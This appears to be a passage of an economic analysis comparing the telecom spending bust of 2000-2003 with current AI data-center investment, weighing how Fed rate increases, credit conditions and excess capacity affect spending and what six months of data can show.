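The Fed raised rates six times between June 1999 and May 2000, by a total of 1.75 percentage points. Telecom spending kept growing through most of that period and fell in 2001, about a year and a half after the first increase. By 2003 it was roughly half its peak. If AI spending responded with a similar delay to the September 2026 increase, it would first fall in early 2028.

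The Fed probably didn't cause most of the collapse in telecom spending. It cut its rate by 4.75 points in 2001, but telecom companies kept reducing their spending. If high rates had been the main problem, lowering them should have helped more.

Credit tightened before spending fell. During 2000, the ten-year Treasury yield dropped by more than a percentage point, but the average spread on junk bonds nearly doubled. The new telecom carriers depended on junk bonds, so they found it harder to borrow. By 2002 the telecom industry owed close to $1 trillion, by a common estimate, and WorldCom alone owed about $40 billion.

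Lenders had good reason to worry. Internet traffic was growing quickly, but carriers had built for much faster growth, and better equipment let each fiber carry more data. By some estimates, only about 3 percent of long-distance fiber was in use in 2001. Prices for capacity collapsed, so carriers could not earn enough from their networks to repay their debts. Excess capacity was probably the main cause of the bust. Many companies had to stop building when they lost access to credit. The Fed's rate increases played a smaller part, perhaps mostly by helping to end the stock market boom.

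The largest AI borrowers are much stronger financially than the new telecom carriers were. Many of those carriers had no profits and needed new loans to pay interest on old ones. Microsoft earned more than $155 billion in operating income in the year to June 2026, and the yearly interest on its $25 billion of new bonds equals about four days of that income. Oracle, CoreWeave and the smaller developers are more like the telecom carriers, because they can't keep building at the current pace without outside money.

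AI companies are also short of capacity, whereas telecom companies had far too much. This difference is less reassuring than the one in profits, because it could disappear quickly if many data centers open at once. Some telecom equipment makers lent money to their own customers, which made demand look stronger than it was. Similarly, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which buys computing power from Amazon. But nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than developers of the most advanced AI models, so most of it does not depend on such arrangements.

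If demand falls short, idle AI chips will be a worse asset than idle fiber was. Much of the unused cable was still useful years later, when internet traffic had caught up, but a chip that sits unused for four years may be worth very little.

### What six months of data can test

Six months is short compared with the time it takes to plan and build a data center, and the Fed's only rate increase of 2026 so far came less than three months ago. The companies will present fuller plans for 2027 early next year, which will be a better test than their 2026 plans because they had already placed many of this year's orders when yields rose.

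The effect of higher rates is hard to isolate because demand for AI can raise both spending and interest rates. If strong demand would have increased planned spending by 8 percent, and higher rates took 2 percentage points off that increase, the plans would still grow by 6 percent, as they did between the spring and October. Anyone comparing only yields and spending would conclude that rates had no effect, or even that higher rates encouraged building. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what the companies would have planned if yields had stayed at their June level.

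Comparing companies partly gets around this problem. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all sell computing to AI customers, so rising demand should help all three, while tighter credit should hurt CoreWeave most and Microsoft least. Oracle's discounted share sale and CoreWeave's falling bond prices fit that pattern. But investors were already worried about weaknesses at both companies before the Fed raised its rate, so the pattern is better evidence that tighter credit had an effect than that the Fed did.

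The expected effect is also small. If companies adjust their hurdle rates as slowly as they have in the past, a 0.6-point rise in yields would increase the income a data center needs by well under 1 percent in the first year. Changes in memory prices or delivery dates could easily hide an effect that small. The growth in spending plans since June is strong evidence against a large, immediate effect, but it can't rule out a small or delayed one.
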